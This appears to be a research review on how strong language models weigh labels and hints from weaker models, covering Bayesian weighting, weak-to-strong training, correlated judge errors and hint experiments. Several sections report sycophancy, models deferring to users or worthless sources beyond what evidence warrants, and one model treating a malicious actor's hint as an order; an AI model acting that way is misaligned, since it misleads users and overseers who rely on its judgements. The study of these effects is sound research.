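# How strong language models weigh labels and hints from weaker models

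## What it means for a strong model to defer to a weak one

Language models now do much of the grading of other language models. A grader, also called a judge, marks a solution right or wrong or picks the better of two answers, and it often has a second opinion from a less accurate model. Suppose a grader, on its own, would give a worked solution to a maths problem a 30% chance of being right. The prompt also includes a weaker model's verdict that the solution is right, along with that model's 75% accuracy on problems of this kind. The grader can stay with "wrong", switch to "right", or raise its estimate somewhat and still answer "wrong".

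Deference means any movement of the strong model's answer towards the weak signal. Some deference is sensible here, because a source that is right three times in four carries information. Over-deference means giving the signal more weight than its reliability warrants, and under-deference means giving it less. Bayes' rule gives the warranted weight if one knows how the source errs. "Strong" and "weak" are relative terms. The strong model is the more accurate of the two on the task when it is trained on correct answers or asked to give them.

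### Two routes from the weak model to the strong one

The weak verdict in the example is a hint, meaning a statement in the prompt that some source favours a particular answer. The 75% is the source's stated accuracy, which may differ from how often it is right. Deference is fairly easy to measure here, because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) did this hundreds of times per question and recorded how far the hint moved the log-odds of the suggested answer.

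The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add. A shift of 0.85 takes a model from 30% to 50%, but only from 90% to about 95%. Measuring shifts in log-odds also captures changes in probability that leave the model's final answer the same, which a count of switched answers misses.

A weak model's labels can also serve as training targets. The weak model labels a large set of examples, and an engineer fine-tunes the strong model to reproduce those labels. The resulting model, called the student, then answers new questions without seeing a label. Since there is no hint to remove for comparison, deference shows only in how closely the student's answers resemble the weak model's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that set up this line of experiments, measured how often the student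 agrees with the weak model on test questions, and how often it does so when the weak model is wrong.

A prompt can include a warning that the source is unreliable, but ordinary fine-tuning has no obvious place for one. It trains the student towards every label, including the wrong ones, unless someone weights or filters them first. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and keeps the high-scoring labels for training. A grader that wrongly follows a hint in its prompt gets one question wrong, while a student that has learned a systematic mistake repeats it whenever that kind of question comes up. Good behaviour with hints in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour after fine-tuning on weak labels, and vice versa.

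### Following and overriding

A label can be right or wrong, and a grader can follow it or override it, which makes four outcomes. The scheme comes from research on people who take advice from AI systems. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, used it to separate how much people rely on advice from how well they do so. For a task with two possible answers, and with every quantity a share of all items, the bookkeeping is exact:

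label accuracy = correct labels followed + correct labels overridden

final accuracy = correct labels followed + wrong labels overridden

Subtract one line from the other, and the grader beats its adviser by the share of wrong labels it overrides minus the share of correct labels it overrides. (With more than two options a grader can throw out a wrong label and land on another wrong answer, so the sum is looser.)

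Suppose a weak model labels 100 solutions and gets 75 right. A strong grader, working alone, gets 80 right, and its errors are unrelated to the weak model's. The strong grader is reliable on 60 of the solutions, where it gets 56 right, and less reliable on the other 40, where it gets 24 right. The weak model is right on 75% of each group.

| Policy | Correct label followed | Wrong label followed | Correct label overridden | Wrong label overridden | Final accuracy |
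|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the label | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Disregard the label | 60 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 80% |
| Follow it on the 40 shaky solutions only | 72 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 86% |
| Follow every correct label, override every wrong one | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100% |

A grader that always follows the label is right 75% of the time, compared with 80% if it ignores the label. But ignoring the label loses useful information, because on the 40 shaky solutions the label is right 30 times and the grader only 24. The selective policy does better than both, but it assumes that the grader can tell which solutions are shaky and that the weak model is still 75% accurate on them. If the two models have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to fail on the same items, the label is probably least accurate on the solutions where the grader needs it.

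How often a decider follows advice is a poor measure of how well it decides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which people follow two thirds of the advice from a system that is right two thirds of the time. Their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they override.

Real decision-makers can fall in the lower part of that range. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%, so overriding did more than twice as much harm as good. Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across four versions of the display, whereas always following the advice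 would have given 75%.

Participants scored best with the fullest display, which gave extra detail and explanations, but they had not become better at spotting errors. They agreed with the advice more often than with the barest display, so they followed more of the correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and caught less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Tests of graders can mislead in the same way when the weak source is right most of the time, because graders who agree with it more can become more accurate without judging any better.

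A grader may also match the label without being influenced by it. In the table, the grader that disregards the label still agrees with it on 65 solutions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by counting how many people switch from their own first answer when the advice contradicts it. This method has a drawback with people, since a first answer can anchor the second. With a language model, an experimenter can avoid that by collecting the unaided answer in a separate run.

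These outcomes are scores for a batch of items. On a single item, a model may have been right to follow a label that turned out to be wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. That seems right, and it means that establishing over-deference requires a pattern across many items rather than one bad grade.

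### Performance gap recovered

For the training route Burns and colleagues condensed the outcome into one figure, which later work has kept. They fine-tune a small model on true labels, measure its accuracy (weak performance), and have it label examples held out from its own training. They fine-tune a strong model on those weak labels and measure its accuracy against the truth (weak-to-strong performance). Then they fine-tune the same strong model on true labels, which gives the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

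PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, then PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, meaning the student has closed half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with true labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. In the original experiments, students' PGR was mostly above 0 and well below 1.

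PGR measures net gains, so students that behave quite differently can have the same PGR. On a two-answer task, the 15-point gain in the example is the number of wrong labels the student overrides per hundred questions, minus the number of correct labels it overrides. One student might override 15 of its supervisor's 40 errors and no correct labels. Another might override 25 errors and 10 correct labels. Both score 75% and have a PGR of 0.5, but the first copies 25 errors and agrees with the supervisor 85% of the time, while the second copies 15 and agrees 65% of the time. A student that always agrees with its supervisor has a PGR of 0, however well it could have done with better labels.

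PGR also becomes noisy when its denominator is small. With a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling at 90%, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.2, so noise in the test set can be mistaken for progress.

### Why the strong model is so often a grader

Much of the interest in weak supervisors comes from a worry about human supervisors. Developers steer today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to a certain kind of bad answer, the assistant learns to produce that kind of answer.

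The procedure works well as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code and nobody can check whether the code is safe to run. People could still judge the code, but their judgements would be fallible, and their role would be roughly that of the weak model in the opening example. Researchers couldn't score experiments on that situation directly, because they wouldn't know the correct answers. So they used a small model in place of the human, on tasks where true labels exist, and kept the true labels for scoring.

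Researchers who train a strong model on a weak model's labels hope to draw on what the strong model learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned a good deal about whether code does what the user asked. If so, the weak labels need only bring that ability out. But the strong model may instead learn to predict what the weak model would have answered, including its errors. Training rewards both behaviors, and they give different answers only where the weak model is wrong.

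The paper stresses two gaps in the analogy, and both suggest that the experiments are easier than the real problem. First, pretraining on human text probably gives future models a detailed picture of how people judge things, so imitating a human supervisor may be easier for them than imitating a small model is for today's strong models. Second, the strong models in these experiments have read a great deal of text by people who perform the tasks well. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level, and those abilities may be harder to draw out with flawed labels.

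Researchers can also test weak supervision directly on grading tasks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) uses judgements of chat responses, mathematical solutions and code. All three have labels to score against, which plenty of important work lacks. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model picked the AI safety research proposal that experienced researchers preferred in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Anthropic cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that on such hard-to-supervise tasks, flawed human judgement lets an automated researcher's errors go undetected.

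### Deference to a source and sycophancy towards a user

Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to go along with what its user seems to believe or want. It resembles deference to a weak label, and researchers often measure both by the same shift in answers. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) calls a model sycophantic about a factual claim when its support for the claim follows the user's stance by more than any new evidence from the user warrants. By that standard, a grader that moves a reasonable distance towards a 75%-accurate label is not sycophantic, just as a patient who changes her mind after a doctor's diagnosis is not flattering the doctor. Usage varies, though, and Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues discuss hint-following as sycophancy even when the hint comes from the user's dog.

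Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from reasonable deference when the source is the user, because a user's opinion is usually some evidence too. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to subtract the effect of that evidence. They ask a model for a probability under three conditions: with no one's opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's prediction, and with the same prediction from the user. They count any shift beyond the one the third party produces as sycophantic. This probably undercounts sycophancy somewhat because, as the researchers point out, mentioning only one outside opinion may already hint at which way the user leans.

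In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a model's confidence to distinguish two kinds of deference. They sample the model's answer to each question many times (100 for most models), then have a user push a wrong alternative. If the model gives way, they call it pure sycophancy when the samples all agreed and uncertainty-driven conformity when they were split. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave way 7.0% of the time when its samples all agreed and 77.2% when they did not. For GPT-5.4 on business questions, the figures were 13.9% and 29.9%.

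The split is useful, but it does not show which changes of answer were justified. A model that gives the same wrong answer a hundred times should still defer to a good source, while an unsure model has little reason to defer to a source that is no better than chance.

The two behaviours appear to overlap substantially. Shapira and colleagues attached false claims to questions that four frontier models could answer correctly, and the models followed claims attributed to experts and reference works more often than claims attributed to the user. Telling a model that only a private factual grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. The researchers interpret factual sycophancy as mostly ordinary updating on the contents of the prompt, with too much weight given to a poor source.

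Making a model less likely to cave to users may also make it less likely to accept valid corrections, and there are signs of this. Across a mix of helpful and misleading suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. In two small open models, the researchers also zeroed 1,000 weights that they had selected only for their part in caving to users. The models then caved less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. The practical risk for a grader is that a model trained or modified to resist its users may also ignore a weak model's label that deserved some weight.

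A strong model can learn to defer to a weak one in training without any user to please. A student that copies its supervisor's errors is fitting its training targets, and calling this sycophancy would be confusing. But sycophancy may also come from learning a supervisor's errors. A long line of work traces it to human raters, who give higher scores to responses that affirm the user, and to reward models that learn the same preference. On that account, the raters were the fallible supervisors, and the assistant learned their bias.

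## How much weight a noisy label deserves in theory

The grader in the opening example gave a solution a 30% chance of being right, and then saw that a 75%-accurate weak model had marked it right. Write p for the grader's own probability that the solution is right, and r for the label's accuracy. If the solution is right, the weak model marks it "right" with probability r. If the solution is wrong, the weak model marks it "right" with probability 1−r. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the solution is right, given the label, are

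p/(1−p) × r/(1−r)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

new log-odds = log(p/(1−p)) + log(r/(1−r))

With r = 0.75, a "right" label adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the grader's log-odds. They rise from −0.85 to 0.25, which raises its probability of "right" from 30% to 56%, so it should switch to "right". A "wrong" label would have subtracted the same amount. When the label and the grader disagree on a yes/no grade, the grader should switch if r is higher than its confidence in its own answer. Here r is 75% and that confidence is 70%.

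Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that a group decides best if each vote has a weight of log(r/(1−r)), where r is the voter's accuracy, provided that the voters err independently and the two options start out equally likely. In a group of two voters who are 90% accurate and three who are 60% accurate, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and the weighted vote 92.7%. The better voters have a weight of 2.20 each and the others 0.41 each, so the weaker three decide only when the better two disagree. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that this weighting rule is the naive Bayes rule of machine learning. A strong grader with one weak label is a group of two, in which the grader's weight varies with its confidence on each item.

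A single accuracy figure can hide which way the weak model errs. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives the more general rule, with separate error rates for the two true answers. Suppose half the solutions in a set are right, and a lenient weak model passes 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones, which makes it 75% accurate. Its "right" multiplies the odds that a solution is right by only 0.95/0.45, or 2.1, while its "wrong" divides them by 0.55/0.05, or 11. A grader that initially gave a solution a 30% chance of being right would raise that to 47.5% after a "right" from this model, and should still judge the solution wrong.

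### More than two options

On a multiple-choice question, the weak model can be wrong in several ways. Suppose there are K options and a wrong label is equally likely to land on any of the K−1 wrong ones. The weak model then names any particular wrong option with probability (1−r)/(K−1), and its label changes the log-odds of the option it names by

log((K−1)r/(1−r))

With K = 2, this formula reduces to the yes/no rule. With four options, a label that is right 75% of the time has a weight of log 9, or 2.20. A label that is right 25% of the time is at chance, so its weight is 0. At 10% accuracy the weight is −1.10, so the grader should consider the named option less likely than before seeing the label. Guo and colleagues use this formula as the benchmark in their experiments with hints from professors and dogs. The models they tested moved towards hints even when the prompt gave the source's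 accuracy as chance.

Real models probably violate the convenient assumption that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Some wrong options evidently attract many models. If a 75%-accurate weak model's errors on a question all go to one option, a label naming that option is worth log 3 instead of log 9.

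### Two labels with the same average accuracy

Suppose a strong grader is 95% accurate on the 60% of items that are easy for it and 60% accurate on the other 40%. Alone, it gets 57% + 24% = 81% of items right. It is also given a weak label that is 75% accurate on both easy and hard items, with errors unrelated to the grader's.

On an easy item, the grader is 95% confident in its own answer, which is log-odds of log 19, or 2.94. A contrary label subtracts 1.10, which lowers that confidence to 86%, so the grader should keep its answer. On a hard item, the log-odds start at only 0.41, and a contrary label lowers the grader's confidence from 60% to 33%, so it should switch. Following the label only on hard items gives 87% accuracy (57% from easy items plus 30% from hard ones), compared with 75% for always following it.

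Now suppose the weak model is 95% accurate on the easy items and 45% accurate on the hard ones. Its average accuracy is still 57% + 18% = 75%, but following it on the hard items now gives 75% overall, six points worse than ignoring it.

| Policy | Label 75% accurate everywhere | Label 95% accurate on easy items, 45% on hard |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard the label | 81% | 81% |
| Always follow it | 75% | 75% |
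| Follow it on hard items only | 87% | 75% |
| Follow it on easy items only | 69% | 81% |

With the second label, no policy gets past 81%. When two sources that are each 95% accurate disagree on an easy item, they are equally likely to be right, and on hard items the label is slightly less accurate than a guess. A prompt stating that the source is 75% accurate would be true of both labels, but deferring on hard items would gain six points with the first and lose six with the second. To decide when to defer, the grader therefore needs the label's accuracy on items like the one it is grading, not just its average accuracy. Here, deferring on hard items helps only if the label is more than 60% accurate on them, which is possible for a label that averages 75% only if it is less than 85% accurate on the easy ones.

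Accuracy does vary in this way among language models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a judge reads an AI agent's trajectory, the record of what the agent did, the judge's error rates can depend on the trajectory. It concludes that an error rate measured on one agent therefore doesn't in general carry over to another. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for mistakes in the answer keys of database-query benchmarks by comparing them with the answers of four language models. It estimates how far to trust each model from features of the query, such as how many tables it joins. On 298 tasks that people had checked by hand, the system reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.919, against 0.890 for a majority vote of the four models. It differs from a plain vote in other ways too, so the finer estimates of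 trust may not account for all of the gain.

### Calibration and a correct accuracy figure

The rule starts from the strong model's own probability, so it works only if that probability is calibrated. A grader is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the items where it is 80% confident, and so on for every other level. Suppose the grader in the example, which is 81% accurate unaided, is 95% confident on every item. It will never defer to a 75%-accurate label, so its accuracy stays at 81% when it could have reached 87%. If it is only 70% confident on every item, it will always defer, and its accuracy will fall to 75%. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), language-model judges are often overconfident, which on its own would lead them to give weak labels too little weight.

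The accuracy figure also has to be roughly right. In the example, any figure between 60% and 95% leads to the same decisions, because it exceeds the grader's confidence on hard items but not on easy ones. Suppose the label is really 75% accurate. If the grader takes it to be 55% accurate, it never follows the label and scores 81%, as it would have alone. If it takes the label to be 97% accurate, it always follows it and scores 75%. So a grader that underestimates a source loses at most the help the source could have given, while one that overestimates it can do worse than with no label at all. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, find that underestimating a source is also usually less harmful than overestimating it when a decision-maker weighs votes from several independent sources. They also prove that if the estimates are right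 on average, the decision-maker achieves the accuracy it expects.

The benchmark also assumes that the stated accuracy is correct. Suppose a prompt says a source is 75% accurate, but the model assigns a 50% probability to the source guessing at random. On a yes/no item, the model should then treat the source as 62.5% accurate, which lowers the label's weight from 1.10 to 0.51 in log-odds. A shift smaller than the benchmark may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about the stated accuracy.

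### Correlated errors and double counting

Adding the label's log-odds to the grader's own is correct only if their errors are independent given the truth. Among wrong solutions, for example, the weak model must be no more likely to pass the ones the strong grader passes than the ones it rejects. The label with 45% accuracy on hard items breaks this condition over the whole set. It and the grader are both wrong on 9.0% of items, whereas independent errors at the same average rates would coincide on 4.8%. The correlation comes entirely from both models being less accurate on the same items, and it goes away if the grader uses separate accuracy figures for easy and hard items.

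Even then, other correlations remain. If the label that is 75% accurate on hard items makes all its errors there on items that the grader also gets wrong, the two agree on 85% of the hard items and are right on 71% of those. The rule would give their shared answer an 82% chance of being right. A grader that follows the rule is overconfident because it treats the label as independent evidence, when the label partly repeats the grader's own mistakes.

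Treating correlated errors as independent inflates confidence, but with a single label on a yes/no question it does not change the best answer. If the grader and the label disagree, one of them is right, and the better bet is whichever is more accurate on that kind of item, however correlated their errors are. With several labels, treating errors as independent can change the answer. Suppose a grader is 80% sure that a solution is wrong and three weak models, each 65% accurate, mark it right. If the models err independently, each verdict multiplies the odds that the solution is right by 1.86, and the probability rises from 20% to 62%. If they always make the same mistakes, the three verdicts count as one and the probability rises only to 32%.

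In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three judges in which a rule that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct accuracy for every judge. They also prove that in some settings where each judge is better than chance, the independence rule keeps making a constant share of errors however many judges vote, while a rule that models the correlations becomes nearly perfect. If the judges' correlations are the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with adjusted weights. Otherwise, it must also account for which pairs of judges agree. Shapley and Grofman give an example in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, so if all three agree, they must all be wrong.

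Correlations between language models are large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth, where φ is the average correlation:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k−1)φ)

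The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The true answers in that study were majority votes of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't explain most of the effect. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, and on a test of chatbot responses with fixed answers they were worth 2.0. Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between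 the errors of three models across 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Shared errors also seem to increase with ability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. This adjustment matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items. With the adjustment, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same for more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. They also found more shared errors between models of similar size. A weak model and a much stronger one may therefore share fewer errors than two frontier models do. Double counting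 is probably a greater danger among several weak labels, if they come from models of similar size and ability.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Where true labels exist, we can measure r by counting. Where they don't, agreement between several sources can substitute for them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, where observers give different answers and nobody has the true one. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rates by treating the guess as correct, uses those rates to reweight the observers and improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Parisi and colleagues warn that the estimates can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad. The resulting error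 rates are a simple noise model, and Wen and colleagues' automated researchers arrived at a learned noise model for weak-to-strong training.

With three sources and yes/no answers, a little algebra is enough, and *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) describes the method. Let a = 2r−1 for each source, so that a is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect source. Let m be the rate at which two sources agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If their errors are independent, m for sources 1 and 2 is a₁ × a₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Three pairs give three equations in three unknowns, and

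a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 65% of items, 1 and 3 on 62%, and 2 and 3 on 60%. Then the three values of m are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, and a₁ is √0.36, or 0.6. Source 1 is therefore 80% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no true labels, gives 75% for source 2 and 70% for source 3.

The square root could also be negative. Three sources with accuracies of 20%, 25% and 30% would agree exactly as often as three with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, so the method needs an outside assumption that most sources beat chance. Language-model versions of the method make a similar choice. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, uses the majority vote to determine which of the two estimated classes counts as "correct".

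The approach works well if its assumptions hold. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that, with independent errors, the estimates converge on the true accuracies as the amount of unlabelled data grows. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four data sets by combining agreement between classifiers with logical constraints, such as some categories excluding each other.

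A strong grader with only one weak adviser can work out the adviser's accuracy from how often they agree, but only if it knows its own accuracy, because the agreement rate depends on both. A grader that is 80% accurate and agrees with an independent label 65% of the time can infer that the label is 75% accurate. This method works worst on hard items, where the grader most needs help. In the earlier example, the grader is 60% accurate on hard items, so it would agree with the 75%-accurate label 55% of the time and with the 45%-accurate label 49% of the time. Telling those two rates apart takes roughly 300 hard items.

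Correlated errors are more serious. Suppose a strong grader is 80% accurate and two weak models are each 70% accurate, but the weak models make mostly the same mistakes and so agree with each other on 90% of items. Each weak model agrees with the grader 62% of the time. The three-source formula then estimates the weak models' accuracy at 95% and the strong grader's at 63%, so a system that used these estimates would override its most accurate source. Torrance (1994), in a thesis on diagnostic tests, describes how the method usually underestimates the error rates of observers who err together and overestimates those of independent observers in the same group.

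The problem was milder in Kohli's panel. On the main data set, the Dawid-Skene procedure was right on 70.7% of items and a simple majority vote on 72.0%. The procedure helped on one of the other three data sets, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Parisi and colleagues show that one can also detect a small "cartel" of sources that share a wrong target, because it leaves a second pattern in the table of agreements. This works only if the cartel is a minority, because when most of the available models share a misconception, the accurate ones are the outliers.

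Without some assumption about how errors depend on each other, any set of votes, even a unanimous one, is compatible with any share of right answers from 0% to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. The range is so wide because the votes might be unrelated to the truth. Checking a judge against true labels can narrow it. Suppose such a check shows that a judge passes at least 90% of right solutions and fails at least 80% of wrong ones, and that the judge passes half of a new batch. If those rates hold for the new batch, the share of right solutions in it lies between 37.5% and 55.6%, however the judge's errors correlate with those of other judges.

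## Experiments with hints and stated accuracy in the prompt

Bayes' rule determines how far a hint from a source of known accuracy should shift a model's log-odds, so researchers can check whether the model weighs hints correctly. They put a hint in the prompt, state how accurate its source is, and measure how far the answer moves. Guo and colleagues did this with two small reasoning models. Both models moved almost as far towards the hint when the stated accuracy was at chance level as when it was 50%. Larger models are harder to persuade to abandon a right answer, but there is much less evidence that they give hints the right weight.

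### How far a hint moves an answer

The main experiment tested three open models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, the researchers picked 800 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of four-option exam questions, and one target option per question. They ignored the answer key and chose targets so that the model's probabilities of picking them without a hint were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1. The hint added to each question was "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". The models reasoned in writing before they answered. Qwen and Gemma answered each question 500 times per condition and SmolLM3 200 times, enough to estimate shifts in log-odds.

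On average, a hint added about the same amount to the target's log-odds whether the model had initially given it 10%, 50% or 90%. The dog's hint added 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the friend's hint added about as much. The professor's added 3.86 and 3.42. A shift of 2.40 takes an option from 30% to 83%, or from 50% to 92%. When the researchers fitted a line relating log-odds with the hint to log-odds without it, the slopes lay between 0.92 and 1.09, where 1 would mean a constant shift. The measured shift shrank as the starting probability approached 100%. This is at least partly an artefact, because the measured rate can hardly rise when a model already picks the target in nearly every sample.

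The hint mostly preserved the relative odds of the other three options. If Qwen gave B three times the probability of C without a hint, it gave B about three and a half times the probability of C after a hint towards A. A formula that raises only the hinted option's odds accounted for 95–99% of the average difference between the answer distributions with and without the hint.

Bayes' rule prescribes this same pattern for a source whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, so the models' responses have roughly the right form, but their size is harder to justify. On a four-option question, the shift of 3.86 for a professor would be correct if the source were 94% accurate, which may be reasonable. The shift of 2.40 for a dog implies 79% accuracy, which is too high.

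The averages also hide large differences between questions. Some targets moved much further than others, and mostly the same ones moved whoever gave the hint. The correlation between the dog's shifts and the friend's was 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3, and the professor's shifts correlated with the average of the other two at 0.75 to 0.83. The researchers therefore write the shift for question q, option i and source s as

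shift = α(s) + η(q, i)

where α is the strength of the source and η is the susceptibility of that option on that question. To test the formula, they withheld a model's responses to one source on a question and predicted them from its responses to the other two. The prediction error was about a third to a quarter of what they got from the source's average alone.

Hints attributed to a dog moved answers on the same questions as hints attributed to a professor. A careful reasoner might trust a professor more on some questions than on others, but expertise can't explain the same pattern for a dog. If larger graders behave similarly, a weak label will sway some grades much more than others for reasons that have little to do with how reliable the label is.

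### What happens when the prompt gives an accuracy

For the test of stated accuracy, Guo and colleagues used 200 question-target pairs each for Qwen and Gemma and tried nine levels of accuracy. The prompt described an independent predictor that was right with a given probability and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. It then gave the predictor's prediction. The description is enough to apply the formula for the warranted shift.

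| Stated accuracy | Warranted shift | Qwen's mean shift | Gemma's mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.003 | 1.723 |
| 1% | −3.497 | 2.826 | 1.679 |
| 5% | −1.846 | 2.526 | 1.515 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.696 | 1.592 |
| 50% | 1.099 | 2.888 | 1.613 |
| 75% | 2.197 | 3.300 | 1.680 |
| 95% | 4.043 | 3.989 | 1.913 |
| 99% | 5.694 | 4.306 | 1.945 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.405 | 2.099 |

As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the warranted shift towards the hint grows by 5.89. Qwen's shift grew by 1.46, about a quarter of that, and Gemma's by 0.40, about a fifteenth. Both models still moved towards the hint at a stated accuracy of 0%, which rules out the option the hint names. Qwen picked that option 49% of the time with no hint and 79% of the time when the predictor was described as always wrong.

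The models gave far too much weight to poor sources, but not always to good ones. At every stated accuracy, Gemma's shift was about right for a source that is between 60% and 73% accurate. It therefore deferred too much when the stated accuracy was 50% or lower, and too little when it was 75% or higher. Qwen's shift was almost exactly right at 95% and too large at every lower level. At 75%, the accuracy of the weak model in the earlier grading examples, Qwen's shift was 1.10 too large and Gemma's was 0.52 too small.

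Doubt about the stated accuracy could explain some of this. A model may have learned that suggestions in prompts are usually right, and so discount a claim that this one is worthless. But when the stated accuracy is at chance, Qwen shifts as much as it should for a source that is 83% accurate. For doubt to explain the whole shift, Qwen would have to disregard the stated accuracy almost completely.

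The design isolates the effect of the description because the targets stayed the same at all nine levels of stated accuracy. They were correct on 44% of Qwen's questions and 40.5% of Gemma's. But the hints didn't come from a real predictor, so the experiment can't show whether following them would have made the models more accurate, or whether the models could have distinguished a weak model's good labels from its bad ones.

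### Negation, malicious sources and warnings

The same models can lower an option's probability when the hint against it is explicit. When the prompt included a professor's view that the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by an average of 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A prediction of D from a source that is always wrong also rules out D, but the model has to infer this, and these models mostly failed to.

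When the prompt attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift dropped to about 0.44 in both models, roughly a fifth of the shift with the dog. The shift was still toward the hinted answer, although a source that knows the answer and wants to mislead should push a model away from it. In some of the written reasoning, the model rejected the suggestion because the source was malicious. In other cases, the model took the suggestion as an order, and Gemma wrote that it had to "select the letter that the hypothetical malicious actor believes is correct".

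Qwen's susceptibility to ordinary hints carried over to some extent to the malicious hint. From its 425 questions with a wrong target, the researchers selected the roughly 20% on which the friend's hint had moved it most. On these, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 on randomly selected questions with similar starting probabilities.

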